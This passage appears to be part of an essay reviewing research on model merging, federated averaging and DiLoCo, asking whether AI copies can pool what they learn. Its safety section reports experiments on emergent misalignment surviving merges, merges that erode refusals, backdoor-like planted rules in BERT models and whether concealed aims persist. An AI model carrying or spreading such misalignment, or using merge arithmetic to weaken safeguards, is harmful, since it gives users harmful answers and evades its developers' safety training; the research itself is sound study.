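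The table shows the average change from the base model's score, in percentage points. Model Stock averages the experts, then moves the result back towards the base, and moves it further when the experts differ more. TSV-M and Iso-C split the changes to each layer into separate directions. TSV-M keeps each expert's strongest directions and reduces the overlap between them, while Iso-C gives every direction of the combined change equal strength.

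| | 2 models | 4 models | 12 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task arithmetic | −0.02 | +0.50 | +1.02 |
| TIES | +0.11 | +0.14 | +0.13 |
| Model Stock | +0.02 | +0.06 | +0.13 |
| TSV-M | −1.41 | −1.75 | −2.36 |
| Iso-C | −0.47 | −1.23 | −5.36 |

Only task arithmetic, the oldest and simplest of the methods, gave reliable gains. The sixth method, an add-on called Subspace Boosting, did about as well when the researchers combined it with task arithmetic and merged all 12 models, but it hurt performance when they merged only two or four. TIES stayed close to the base model partly because the researchers kept only the largest 10% of each model's changes and multiplied the result by 0.1.

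Iso-C was the best method Horoi and colleagues tried on laboratory experts for eight image tasks, peaking at 84.6%, far ahead of TIES, but it was the worst on public language models. Both Iso-C and TSV-M moved the weights much further from the base model than the other methods did, which may have taken the merged models out of the region where averaging works.

Even the gain from task arithmetic may have come partly from diluting the side effects of fine-tuning. Only a quarter of the public models scored higher than their own base on these general benchmarks, and on average they scored 1.1 points lower. For one of the four base models, no merge of four or more experts beat the best single fine-tuned version. For the other three, merging all 12 experts beat the best single version by 0.8 to 1.7 points, so the models did have complementary strengths, but current methods make very little use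 of them.

A more elaborate approach is to merge models repeatedly and select among the results. In *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution*, Dai, Meinardus and colleagues (2026) start with a few fine-tuned versions of one base model. In each round they mix the task vectors of randomly chosen pairs, add noise to the weights and test the resulting models on problems written by a larger language model. They discard models that produce gibberish and keep a varied set of good ones for the next round.

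With one of the base models, the process produced a single model that beat the best starting model on a broad test of knowledge, so repeated merging doesn't necessarily weaken abilities. But most of the reported benefit came from using several models side by side. In tests on four base models, at least one of three evolved models solved a question about 4% more often than at least one of three hand-picked experts, and 2.5% more often than a single general model given three tries at each question. This kind of selection can protect only the abilities that the problems test, so an AI company that merged its specialists every week would need a test for everything it wanted them to retain.

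## What survives a merge: facts, combined skills and safety training

A merged model can keep 90% of the average score of the models it was made from and still lose nearly everything that only one of them had learned. Standard benchmarks rarely reveal this, because they mostly test abilities that several of the models share. But the argument about AI risk depends on the case where one AI discovers something the others need. It also matters whether a merged AI can apply two kinds of expertise to one problem, and what happens to its goals.

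### Facts that only one model has learned

In *Fuse to Forget*, Zaman, Choshen and Srivastava (2023) wanted to use merging to make language models forget biases and private data. They fine-tuned four copies of GPT-2, each on 3,000 news passages, of which 1,000 were the same for all four. They then scored how well each model predicted the passages relative to the original GPT-2. A score of 1 means no better than GPT-2, and lower scores mean stronger memory.

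| | Passages only one copy saw | Passages every copy saw |
|---|---|---|
| A single copy, on its own passages | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Average of two copies | 0.48 | 0.23 |
| Average of three | 0.66 | 0.24 |
| Average of four | 0.76 | 0.24 |
| One model trained on all four datasets | 0.35 | 0.36 |

Merging preserved almost all memory of the shared passages, but memory of the others faded with each added model. Measured by the logarithm of the score, which roughly tracks the improvement in loss, the averages of two, three and four copies kept about 47%, 28% and 18% of what a single copy had memorised. These figures are slightly below the half, third and quarter expected from simple dilution. Joint training on all four datasets kept 68%.

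Training the copies for longer did not help the merged model retain more. A copy scored 0.39 on its own passages after 5 passes through the data and 0.10 after 20, where lower scores mean better memorisation. Averages of three such copies scored 0.68 after 5 passes and 0.70 after 20, so the extra memorisation was lost in the merge.

In another experiment, Zaman and colleagues planted artificial rules in BERT models that classified film reviews as positive or negative. One rule made the model call a review negative whenever a meaningless token appeared. They then averaged six models, each with a different rule. The merged model followed the rules at about chance level but classified ordinary reviews slightly better than the six models did. When two models shared a rule, their average kept it. *Forgetting of task-specific knowledge in model merging-based continual learning* (2025) reports the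 same pattern in image models, where merging preserves shared knowledge and interferes with the rest.

Remembering the wording of a passage is different from knowing a fact. In *Will it Merge?*, Rahamim, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) tested individual facts. They asked a Llama model with 3 billion weights 1,931 factual questions, each with eight possible answers, and it got 824 wrong. For each question it missed, they trained a separate adapter on the relevant Wikipedia page, and 639 of these adapters corrected the answer. They then merged each successful adapter with 50 others, several times over, and checked whether the merged model still answered that adapter's question correctly.

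Some facts survived every merge and others survived none. The best predictor of survival was how close the base model had come to the right answer before fine-tuning. The size of the weight changes and the difficulty of the text predicted very little. The most durable facts stayed durable whichever adapters were merged, so survival depended more on the fact than on the other adapters. The pattern was similar for whole tasks. Among 81 adapters that were at least 99% accurate on their own tasks, those for tasks the base model already did well lost the least accuracy when merged with ten others.

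This is discouraging for pooling discoveries. A fact that the base model almost knows needs only a small change to its weights, which can survive a lot of dilution, but a real discovery is likely to be far from anything the base model would have guessed. Multiple-choice questions are also an easy test, since a model can pick the right answer from a list without being able to produce it unprompted. However, the link with prior knowledge did not appear when Rahamim and colleagues used plain averaging on adapters for a Qwen model.

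They also gave a larger share of the merge to adapters for tasks the base model did badly. With four tasks, this protected the weak tasks with little loss on the strong ones. But the shares must add up to one, so a group with a thousand discoveries could not favour all of them in this way.

For plain facts, passing on the text may work better than passing on weights. *Where Should a Document Live* (2026) tests adapters that each store one document. When a question called for several documents, the researchers merged the adapters for the five most relevant ones. Four merging methods scored within about a point of one another, which suggests that the problem is combining separately trained adapters at all. Even without merging, adapters did worse than the text. One Gemma model scored 50.8 on questions about single documents when it used adapters, compared with 68.9 when the document was in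 the prompt.

Knowledge that all the experts inherited from their base should survive merging better. A study by He and colleagues found that merged models kept more of it when the scaling factor was small, because a small factor leaves the model near its base. But *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) reports that averaging a Qwen base model with its coding version caused moderate forgetting compared with the coding version alone, and brought back little of what that version had lost. The paper suggests that the two models' weights had drifted further apart than in most merging studies.

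### Keeping two skills and using them together

A merged model that can still do chemistry and still understand French may fail at chemistry questions in French. Most multi-task benchmarks test each skill separately, so they would miss this. Retaining the individual skills is also hard. *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (2026) describes merges of three specialist models, one each for list puzzles, string puzzles and arithmetic. On hard versions of the tasks, the averaged model did better than the best specialist in that specialist's weakest subject, but only equalled it overall. Sending each question to the right specialist did better than either model.

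*LoRA Soups* (Prabhakar, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known success in using two skills together. The researchers trained one adapter on mathematics and another on coding, then tested the merged adapters on school mathematics problems with awkwardly large numbers. The model had to work out the steps and write them as a short program, which a computer then ran. The researchers tuned the merge proportions for each layer on a small sample of both training sets.

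| | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Base model | 5.9% |
| Coding adapter | 8.0% |
| Mathematics adapter | 14.2% |
| One adapter trained on both datasets | 18.8% |
| Merged adapters | 21.1% |

Prabhakar and colleagues argue that the merged model must have combined the two skills. The coding adapter raised the base model's score by about 2 points and the mathematics adapter raised it by about 8, so the problems that at least one adapter could solve made up at most about 16% of the total. The merged model solved 21%, so at least about 5% of the total were problems that neither adapter could solve alone.

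The argument assumes that each adapter still solves every problem the base model solved. If the adapters had lost some of those problems and gained others, they could have solved entirely different sets. Together these would cover up to 22.2% of the problems, so the merged model's score would not require a new ability. The assumption is plausible, and the merged model's lead over joint training is good evidence in any case. But these two skills are also easy to separate, because one supplies the reasoning and the other the form it is written in. The jointly trained model did worse partly because it did not always write code, whereas the merged models did so more than 99% of the time.

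The method worked less well in other experiments. Merging an adapter trained on a *Dungeons & Dragons* manual with one trained to follow instructions produced a model that answered questions about the game fairly well, but not as well as a model that could consult the manual. When Prabhakar and colleagues merged three adapters that had learned the same task with differently formatted prompts, every merging method did worse than joint training.

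### Joining two facts

Chen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) ran a stricter test in *Position*. They trained one adapter on who was married to whom and another on where those spouses lived, using invented facts that the base model could not already know. They then tested whether the merged model could answer where a person's spouse lived. They tried both averaging the adapters and routing between them, on models with 3 to 70 billion weights. With only these two adapters, accuracy stayed below 10%, even with prompts for step-by-step reasoning.

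They also give a theoretical explanation, proved for a simplified one-layer network. Suppose one adapter stores the fact that Ana's spouse is Ben, and the other that Ben lives in Oslo. The question "Where does Ana's spouse live?" resembles the first adapter's training prompts because it mentions Ana and a spouse, so that adapter makes the answer "Ben" more likely. The question resembles the second adapter's prompts only in asking where someone lives, so that adapter makes "Oslo" slightly more likely. Adding the adapters gives a mixture of the two answers. To answer correctly, the model must first find Ben and then look up where he lives, but adding weight changes within one layer doesn't provide that second step. Real models have many layers that could carry out the steps in turn, so the experiments are stronger evidence than the proof.

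Chen and colleagues reduced this failure by also training both adapters on worked examples of two-step questions about other, invented people. With routing, accuracy rose to between 74% and 95%, depending on the model. When only one adapter was trained on the examples, accuracy was between 9% and 35%. Specialists may therefore be able to combine their facts if they have all been trained in the same way of doing so, which a company could arrange in advance. Language models also often struggle to connect two facts without writing out the steps, so merging is not the only obstacle.

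The same researchers question how far the success with mathematics and code extends, because the test problems were mostly familiar questions with the size of the numbers changed. In their own test, they trained adapters on easier mathematics problems and tested the combined adapters on longer ones. A mathematics model with 7 billion weights solved 68% of the longer problems by itself, 34% with the averaged adapters and 27% with routing. The model had learned to solve problems by writing code, and training the adapters on solutions in ordinary language may have made it do so less often.

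Results are more hopeful for facts stored in documents. *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory* (2026) cites an earlier system, PRAG, in which merged adapters helped a model answer questions that drew on several short documents. *Latent Merger* (2026) uses a hypernetwork, a network that reads a document and produces an adapter for it in one pass. The method merges the hypernetwork's internal summaries of the documents, then generates a single adapter from the result. With two different hypernetworks, this beat the standard method of merging finished adapters on questions about several documents. It depends on a shared, specially trained encoder, so it resembles Patel's idea of models exchanging internal representations as much as it resembles merging in the strict sense.

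### Abilities that appear only with joint training

Joint training sometimes produces an ability that neither specialist has. In *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging*, Zhou and Rodolà (2026) asked whether merging can do the same. They studied activation oracles, which are adapters that read the numbers inside another model as it runs and answer questions about them. One oracle had learned to classify these numbers, a second had learned to answer questions about the model's instructions, and a third had trained on both tasks. The researchers then tested whether the oracles could find a secret word that another model had learned to conceal, a task none of them had practised.

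The jointly trained oracle found the word in 23.7% of cases, while neither specialist exceeded 9.5%. The merges all scored between 6.2% and 12.6%. The best merge kept 84% of the joint oracle's above-chance performance at classifying internal states, so testing only that trained skill would have made the merge look successful.

The reason is partly geometric. A weighted merge adds α times one expert's task vector and β times the other's to the base model, so it can reach only points on a plane through the base model. Joint training moved the weights mostly off this plane. Zhou and Rodolà looked for the α and β that came closest to the jointly trained model. The best choice accounted for only 37% of the squared length of the joint task vector in one model and 30% in another. The experts' task vectors were almost orthogonal, so conflict between them was not the main problem.

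As the researchers added more of the missing part of the joint task vector to the closest merge, success at finding the secret word rose steadily from 9.7% to 23.7%. The missing part scored zero by itself. It was useful only in combination with the two merged experts, and contained no separate skill that a third expert could have supplied.

This result bears on Sotala and Valpola's example of the economist and the physicist. If seeing the link between two fields requires having studied them together, merging two specialists will not reveal it, though further training of the merged model might. However, one family of adapters is too little evidence for a general rule, and the mathematics and coding merge outscored joint training. Merging seems to work best when each expert supplies a distinct part of the job and the base model can already combine them.

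### Refusals and other safety training

Safety training changes what a model tends to do more than what it can do. In *Model Merging and Safety Alignment: One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch*, Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues (2024) warned early on that popular merging methods pass on misalignment along with expertise. They proposed guiding the merge with generated examples of safe behaviour and of the expert models' subjects.

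Later work suggests that the outcome depends on how many of the models share the fault. Fine-tuning a model on bad advice in one narrow field can make it generally misaligned, so that it gives harmful answers to unrelated questions. Zhou and Rodolà took a Qwen adapter that had become misaligned this way after training on bad medical advice. They mixed it with either another generally misaligned adapter, trained on risky financial advice, or a harmless adapter of the same size. The table shows the share of general misalignment that remained after each mix.

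| Second adapter's share of the mix | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second adapter also misaligned | 89% | 91% | 83% | 96% | 95% |
| Second adapter harmless | 78% | 62% | 37% | 10% | 1% |

Results for a Llama model were similar. Merging two adapters that had different training but the same bad disposition preserved it almost intact, while mixing in a harmless adapter reduced it by much more than that adapter's share of the mix. An equal mix with a harmless adapter still contains half of the original weight changes, but almost none of the general misalignment. Hammoud and colleagues' warning may still apply to many real merges, because fine-tuning often weakens safety training and several experts in a merge may have the same weakness.

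The narrow habit of giving bad medical advice survived merging better than general misalignment did. When the harmless adapter made up 40% of the mix, 37% of the bad medical advice remained, compared with 10% of the general misalignment. A developer who tested the merged model only on general questions might therefore wrongly conclude that it was safe. In one test without matched sizes, though, a strongly aligned adapter removed both kinds of bad behaviour when it made up only 10% of the mix.

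Merging can also upset the balance between two kinds of good behaviour. Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, fine-tuned two versions of a small Gemma model, one to grade the harmfulness of medical requests on a four-point scale and the other to refuse many kinds of harmful request. They merged the two with equal weight, first when the refusal model had been trained on far more data and then when both had been trained on the same amount.

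| | Correct harm grades | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.3% | 28.7% |
| Grading model | 77.0% | 0.8% |
| Refusal model, more data | 0.8% | 88.0% |
| Plain average, more refusal data | 12.7% | 81.1% |
| Refusal model, equal data | 0.4% | 77.0% |
| Plain average, equal data | 10.5% | 58.8% |
| DARE combined with TIES, equal data | 20.0% | 29.2% |

In the first merge, the refusal model's behaviour dominated. Its task vector was four to five times as long as the grading model's in every layer, and the two were almost orthogonal, so the dominance came more from the difference in size than from the vectors opposing each other. Using equal data weakened the refusals but did not restore the grading. The last merge refused about as often as the base model and graded less accurately than random guessing among four grades would, so it resembled neither parent. Choudhary and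 colleagues tested only one pair of behaviours in a very small model and did not try other proportions, which might have preserved both.

Developers also use merging to repair safety training that fine-tuning has damaged. *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (2025) reports that averaging a model's weights from before and after fine-tuning reduces the damage and improves performance on the new task. *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs* (2025) mixes the task vector of each Llama model specialized in medicine or finance with one from safety training. The specialized models became much safer and lost little or none of their skill.

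Song and Zheng note that cautious merges may leave safety problems unfixed, while aggressive ones can make a model less fluent and less capable. They also warn that people could misuse the same arithmetic to weaken safeguards. The effect on safety also depends on which earlier version of the model is merged in. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) examines merges with the original base model, which has had no safety training. Merging made the models more likely to produce toxic text, approaching the base model's level, but hardly changed their scores on hazardous knowledge. Merging can therefore change a model's dispositions while leaving its knowledge mostly unchanged.

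*Adapter Merging Reactivates Latent Reasoning Traces* (2026) finds that conflicts between adapters in a model's last layers can make the model's reasoning leak into its answers. The fault is minor, but it shows that testing each adapter separately is not enough to predict how the merged model will behave.

### Whose goals would a merged model have?

The premise of common goals is most plausible for copies of one AI. If the copies have the same disposition, merging should preserve it even when they have learned different subjects, as it did for the two misaligned adapters. This matters for the risk argument because merging would also preserve the original AI's goals if they were dangerous.

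Merging AIs that have different goals would not reliably produce the compromise that Sotala and Valpola imagined. An equal mix of weights can behave like one parent or much like the base model, and a disposition that only one parent has may disappear. The parent whose training changed its weights most could dominate even if it is no wiser or more capable than the other.

These experiments measure answers to short prompts, which may reveal little about the goals an AI would pursue over weeks of work. Nobody seems to have merged two agents with conflicting long-term aims and watched what the merged agent did, or checked whether a concealed aim survives repeated merging. Zhou and Rodolà tested only adapters, so it is also unknown whether general misalignment fades as quickly when all the weights are merged. Researchers could train two copies of one base model as agents with different harmless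 aims, merge them, and see which aim the merged agent pursues when it cannot satisfy both.

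## Copies that average their weights while they learn

One-off merges combine models that have already finished learning. Developers of large models also train many copies of one model at once and combine what the copies learn during training, which is much closer to what Hinton describes. The methods differ mainly in how long the copies train separately between averages.

### Averaging at every step

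Training a large language model on one chip would take far too long. Developers therefore run copies of the model on many groups of chips and give each copy a share of every batch of text. In data-parallel training, each step goes as follows:

1. All the copies start with the same weights.
2. Each copy computes the gradient of the loss on its own share of the batch.
3. The copies exchange their gradients and average them.
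4. Every copy takes the same step against the average, so the copies are identical again.

Suppose four copies each process an equal share of a batch and compute slopes of 0.8, 0.2, −0.4 and 0.2 for some weight. The average is 0.2, so with a learning rate of 0.1 all four copies lower the weight by 0.02. A single computer that processed the whole batch would compute the same slope, apart from rounding, because the slope of an average loss is the average of the slopes.

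In data-parallel training, the copies never know different things, so they have nothing to merge in the way experts would. The process is more like one model reading many pages at once than a group of models sharing what they know.

It also needs constant communication. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, simulated training a model with 405 billion weights across separate data centres. In their simulation, the connection between the centres had to carry about 126 gigabits per second for the chips to spend even half their time computing. One slow or broken chip can also hold up all the others. Both problems shrink if the copies can work alone for longer.

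### Federated averaging

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, wanted to train models on the text and photographs on people's phones without collecting the data. Phones have slow connections, so exchanging gradients at every step was out of the question. Their method, federated averaging, works in rounds:

1. A server picks some phones at random and sends them the current model.
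2. Each phone trains its copy on its own data, usually for many steps.
3. Each phone sends back its new weights and keeps its data.
4. The server averages the weights, counting each phone in proportion to its number of training examples, and the next round begins.

If phone k has nₖ examples out of a total of n, and its training ends at weights wₖ, then

new weights = (n₁/n) × w₁ + (n₂/n) × w₂ + …

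As in Hinton's description, the server can average the changes in the weights instead. Here is one round for a single weight and three phones:

| Phone | Examples | Share | Change | Share × change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0.1 | +1.0 | +0.1 |
| B | 300 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 600 | 0.6 | −0.5 | −0.3 |
| All | 1,000 | 1.0 | | −0.2 |

If the weight was 2.0 before the round, averaging lowers it to 1.8 on all three phones, even though phone A had raised it to 3.0. The weight would have risen by about 0.17 if the phones counted equally, but phones with more data count for more. This gives every example equal influence, but if phone A had learned something that the others had no chance to see, the round would move the weight the wrong way.

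When every phone participates and takes just one step on all its data before averaging, the method is the same as data-parallel training. More local steps reduce communication but make the pooling only approximate, as with task vectors.

McMahan and colleagues first tested whether averaging would work. They trained two small classifiers of handwritten digits on separate sets of 600 images, going through each set 20 times. Averaging the two networks' weights produced a bad model when the networks had started from different random weights, but when they had started from the same ones, the average had a much lower loss on the full set of 60,000 images than either network.

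The second result was partly luck, since a shared random start was not enough for any of the larger networks that Frankle and colleagues tested. Federated averaging depends less on this luck than a one-off merge does, because all the copies start each round from the same model, which has already had some training after the first round.

McMahan and colleagues then counted how many rounds it took to reach a set accuracy on two tasks, recognizing the digit images and predicting the next letter in Shakespeare's plays. They either shuffled the digits across the clients (the devices holding the data) or sorted them so that most clients had only two of the ten digits. For the plays, the uneven split gave each speaking role its own client.

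| | One step per round | Many steps per round (best setting) |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, shuffled | 626 rounds | 18 rounds |
| Digits, mostly two per client | 483 | 173 |
| Shakespeare, shuffled | 2,488 | 192 |
| Shakespeare, one role per client | 3,906 | 41 |

Training alone for longer between averages greatly reduced communication in three of the four cases. It helped much less with the sorted digits, where some settings needed more rounds than the one-step method. The uneven Shakespeare data was easier than the shuffled data, perhaps because a few roles have many lines to learn from. In a larger test on social media posts by more than 500,000 authors, with 200 clients in each round, the number of rounds fell from 820 to 35.

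### When the copies see different data

Averaging goes wrong when clients with different data train alone for too long. Suppose a model has one weight, w. Client A's loss is 9w² and client B's is (w − 10)². The sum of the losses is lowest at w = 1, where it is 9 + 81 = 90. If the clients averaged their gradients at every small step, they would settle at w = 1, where A's slope of 18 and B's slope of −18 cancel.

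If each client instead finishes training before they average, A ends at 0 and B at 10. The average is 5, where the losses add up to 225 + 25 = 250. Another round gives the same average, because A returns to 0 and B to 10. Averaging counts both clients equally, even though A's loss rises much faster than B's as the value moves away from each client's best. If the clients had the same data, they would have the same best value and the problem would disappear.

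In *Federated Learning with Non-IID Data*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2018) measured how much accuracy federated averaging loses when clients hold different kinds of data. They used small networks and ten clients. When the data was shuffled and spread evenly across clients, federated averaging did about as well as ordinary training. When each client had examples of only one class, accuracy fell by up to 11 percentage points on handwritten digits, 51 on small photographs and 55 on spoken commands. When each client had two classes, the largest losses were about 2, 16 and 15 points.

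They also tried milder degrees of unevenness. Their measure takes the gap between a client's share of each class and that class's share of the whole dataset, then adds up the gaps. With ten equally common classes, a client with the same mix as everyone else scores 0, and a client with a single class scores 0.9 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.8. A client with 46% of its examples in one class and 6% in each of the others scores 0.72. These are the accuracies for small photographs:

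| Unevenness | 0 | 0.72 | 1.08 | 1.44 | 1.62 | 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 81.0% | 80.2% | 78.2% | 73.8% | 69.1% | 44.0% |

So copies can specialise a good deal with little loss of accuracy, but accuracy collapses when they have almost nothing in common. Starting the copies from the same trained network did not prevent this. When Zhao and colleagues started from a network already trained on the photographs, federated averaging on very uneven data made the network less accurate.

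Their remedy was to give every client the same small collection of examples from all the classes. Sharing 5% of the data this way raised accuracy on the photographs by about 30 points. *Protocol Choices Matter More Than the Aggregation Algorithm* (2026) describes several other remedies. FedProx penalises each client for moving away from the shared model. SCAFFOLD estimates how much each client's data skews its updates and subtracts that estimate from its gradients. Other methods leave the clients' training unchanged and change how the server applies their average.

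SCAFFOLD uses the rule

corrected gradient = own gradient − own average gradient last round + everyone's average gradient last round

In the example with two clients, suppose both start at w = 1 and last round's gradients were also computed there. Client A's corrected gradient is 18 − 18 + 0 = 0, so it stays at the compromise, w = 1, instead of drifting to w = 0.

In theory, SCAFFOLD removes the slowdown from uneven data. But Khandelwal, Crawshaw and Liu (2026) note in *How Edge of Stability Hinders SCAFFOLD in Federated Optimization* that it does not usually beat plain federated averaging when training deep networks. They attribute this to the loss becoming more sharply curved as training goes on. Gradients then change quickly as the weights change, so last round's gradients poorly predict this round's. They found the expected link between curvature and SCAFFOLD's errors, though only in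 small image networks.

Sharing data, penalising distance and correcting gradients all keep the copies more alike. This is sensible if the aim is one good model, but less helpful if each copy is meant to learn something the others haven't.

### DiLoCo

In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind adapted federated averaging to language models spread over several data centres. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, let each copy train alone for 500 steps. The copies then average their weight changes, and one outer update applies the result to the shared model. The outer update has momentum, which means that it also carries forward part of the earlier changes:

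v = μ × (previous v) + Δ

new weights = old weights + η × (Δ + μ × v)

Here Δ is the average change in this round, and v is a running total of past changes. Douillard and colleagues set η to 0.7 and μ to 0.9. If Δ for some weight is −0.2 in each of the first two rounds, the weight moves by −0.27 and then by −0.38. Changes that recur from round to round build up, while changes that keep reversing tend to cancel.

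DiLoCo connects most of the methods covered so far. Without momentum, it produces a model soup if it runs for a single round with plain averaging, and it becomes data-parallel training if each copy takes one local step per round. Horoi, Thérien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* that each round without momentum is an instance of task arithmetic, with the shared model at the start of the round as the base and the copies' changes as the task vectors. The main experiment in *DiLoCo* merged eight copies 128 times.

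That experiment used a model with 150 million weights. Douillard and colleagues measured its perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between, so lower is better. Eight copies reached 15.02. Data-parallel training on the same amount of text reached 15.30 and needed 500 times as much communication. A single machine that took eight times as many steps in sequence reached 14.72, but needed eight times as long.

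Uneven data did no harm when Douillard and colleagues sorted the text into clusters of similar passages and gave each copy one cluster. Eight copies ended at 15.02 with sorted text and 15.08 with shuffled text. Zhao and colleagues did find harm, but in a different kind of case. Passages about cooking and law share most of their grammar and vocabulary, whereas a client that sees only pictures of cats can do well by labelling every picture a cat.

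Adding more copies soon stopped helping. Every copy did the same amount of training, so more copies read more text in total:

| Copies | 1 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity, sorted text | 16.23 | 15.18 | 15.02 | 14.91 | 14.96 |

Sixty-four copies together processed eight times as much text as eight copies, but the shared model was only 0.06 better. Anyone whose argument relies on millions of copies therefore cannot assume that a group learns in proportion to its size.

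### Scaling laws for DiLoCo

Charles and colleagues measured how DiLoCo's results change with model size. They trained models with 35 million to 10 billion weights, using one, two, four or eight copies that synchronised every 30 steps. The total amount of text was fixed for each model size, so each copy trained on less text when there were more copies. The table gives the final loss compared with data-parallel training.

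| Weights | Data-parallel loss | 2 copies | 4 copies | 8 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | 3.485 | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | 2.653 | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | 2.326 | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 10 billion | 2.090 | −0.2% | +0.3% | – |

Larger models lost less from training as separate copies, and the largest ones did slightly better with two copies than with data-parallel training. Momentum probably explains some of this gain, since DiLoCo with a single copy, which has nothing to merge, also beat data-parallel training at every size.

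A formula fitted to models of up to 2.4 billion weights summarises the results for N weights and M copies:

loss ≈ 19.2 × N^(−0.0985) × M^0.0116

According to this formula, doubling the number of copies raises the loss by about 0.8%. A model with about 10% fewer weights should have a 1% higher loss, so the penalty for eight copies of a large model is small. The formula is a simplification, because it gives the same percentage penalty at every model size.

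It also seems too optimistic for large groups. For 128 copies, it implies a penalty of about 6% compared with one copy. But when Horoi and colleagues split the training of a model with 178 million weights among as many as 128 copies, the loss rose above the data-parallel level by 2.4% with 8 copies, 6.8% with 32 and 16.5% with 128. Each of the 128 copies processed only about 4,000 tokens per step, so noisy steps may explain part of that last increase.

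They then replaced the plain average with several other merging methods. TIES and DARE did not help. Iso-C, which did badly on public language models, cut the penalty for 128 copies to 9.7% when combined with momentum. The public models had trained apart for much longer, so a method that suits frequent small merges may not suit one large merge.

The copies can also train for longer between averages with only a modest loss of quality. With eight copies, Horoi and colleagues found that synchronising every 240 steps instead of every 30 raised DiLoCo's loss by 2%. Douillard and colleagues tried intervals of up to 2,000 steps and found that quality declined slowly as the interval grew. Charles and colleagues tried intervals of up to 300 steps and found that longer intervals harmed larger models less. In their simulation of the model with 405 billion weights, synchronising every 100 steps reduced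 the bandwidth needed from 126 gigabits per second to 2.

Another team reproduced the method in *OpenDiLoCo* (2024), with copies running in three countries at once. In a shorter run, eight copies did clearly worse than data-parallel training, which fits the pattern that extra copies take a long time to improve results.

### Training across four regions

In April 2026, Google DeepMind announced a version of DiLoCo in which the copies no longer wait for one another. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that the company trained a model with 12 billion weights across four regions of the United States, over connections of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. Training was more than 20 times faster than it would have been with conventional synchronisation over the same connections. In tests with Google's Gemma 4 models, the new method averaged 64.1% on benchmarks, compared with 64.4% for data-parallel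 training. In a simulation with eight data centres, it needed 0.84 gigabits per second of bandwidth, while data-parallel training needed 198.

Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, divide each copy's weights into 24 pieces and synchronise one piece at each step, in rotation. A central program merges the versions of that piece that arrive in time and sends the result to every copy. If the chips running one copy fail, the other copies keep training and that copy catches up later. With eight copies, the method matched data-parallel training on models of up to 9 billion weights.

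The copies' changes were almost orthogonal, even though they had nearly the same weights and were learning the same task. When M changes of equal length are orthogonal, their average is shorter than each of them by a factor of √M, so the average of 16 changes has a quarter of the length. The team therefore averages the lengths and directions separately, which restores the full length. For a small model trained with 16 copies, this raised the average score from 52.7 to 54.5 on text and from 28.2 to 33.6 on images.

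Restoring the length also reduces dilution. A plain average of 16 changes keeps one sixteenth of what any one copy did, while the lengthened average keeps a quarter. With M copies, the lengthened average keeps 1/√M instead of 1/M, so with a million copies it would still keep only a thousandth of each copy's change.

After each merge, the new shared weights replace each copy's own. The researchers tried letting copies keep part of their own weights, which had helped earlier with just two copies, but with more copies full replacement worked best. So a copy keeps only as much of its own learning as survives in the average, rather than keeping all of it and adding what the others learned.

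### How fast could copies share what they know?

A trillion weights at two bytes each come to 2 trillion bytes, or 16 trillion bits. At 5 gigabits per second, sending them takes

16,000,000,000,000 / 5,000,000,000 = 3,200 seconds

or about 53 minutes. A person who speaks 150 words a minute, at about six characters a word, produces text at roughly 120 bits per second. At that rate, 16 trillion bits would take more than 4,000 years of non-stop talking.

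Copies can also compress what they exchange. When the Decoupled DiLoCo team tested a small model and sent each weight change in 4 bits instead of 16, the loss rose by 0.09%. With 2 bits, it rose by 32%. If 4 bits were enough for a trillion weights, an exchange would take about 13 minutes. It could also happen while the copies keep training, since 300 training steps of the 405-billion-weight model would take over two hours at the 26 seconds per step that Charles and colleagues estimate.

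The comparison with speech makes the advantage look larger than it is, because most of those bits are not new knowledge. McMahan and colleagues note that an update can never contain more information than the data that produced it. If a copy has learned from 10 million words of text, the text is about 60 million bytes and would take a tenth of a second to send over the same connection, while sending the weights takes over 30,000 times as long.

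Exchanging weights saves the copies the work of learning. If a thousand copies each study a different thousandth of a library, none of them has to study the rest. People can't divide up their studying this way, because a student who receives a colleague's books still has to read them. This part of Hinton's comparison holds up well, even if the trillion bits do not measure how much the copies have learned.

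### Copies that work apart for months

Synchronised copies can match a single model trained on all the data, which one-off merges often fail to do. With two to eight copies and models of several billion weights, the difference in loss is about 1% or less. This is strong evidence for Hinton's version of the claim, and it comes from a developer's real training runs as well as small experiments.

The common-ancestor limit hardly matters for copies that keep synchronising, because their relevant ancestor is the model they shared at the last exchange, which may be a few minutes old. Douillard and colleagues even started DiLoCo from random weights, and the final perplexity was only 0.1 worse than when they started from a pretrained model. The longer copies go without synchronising, the more they resemble separately trained experts, and the more merging them causes the same kind of losses.

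During pretraining, the text supplies the right answer for every next word, so each copy always has a clear error to learn from. An AI at work in a hospital or a law firm would not always have one. An agent that negotiates a contract may find out months later whether it did well, and may never find out why. It would first need a way to turn that experience into useful weight changes, which averaging does not provide.

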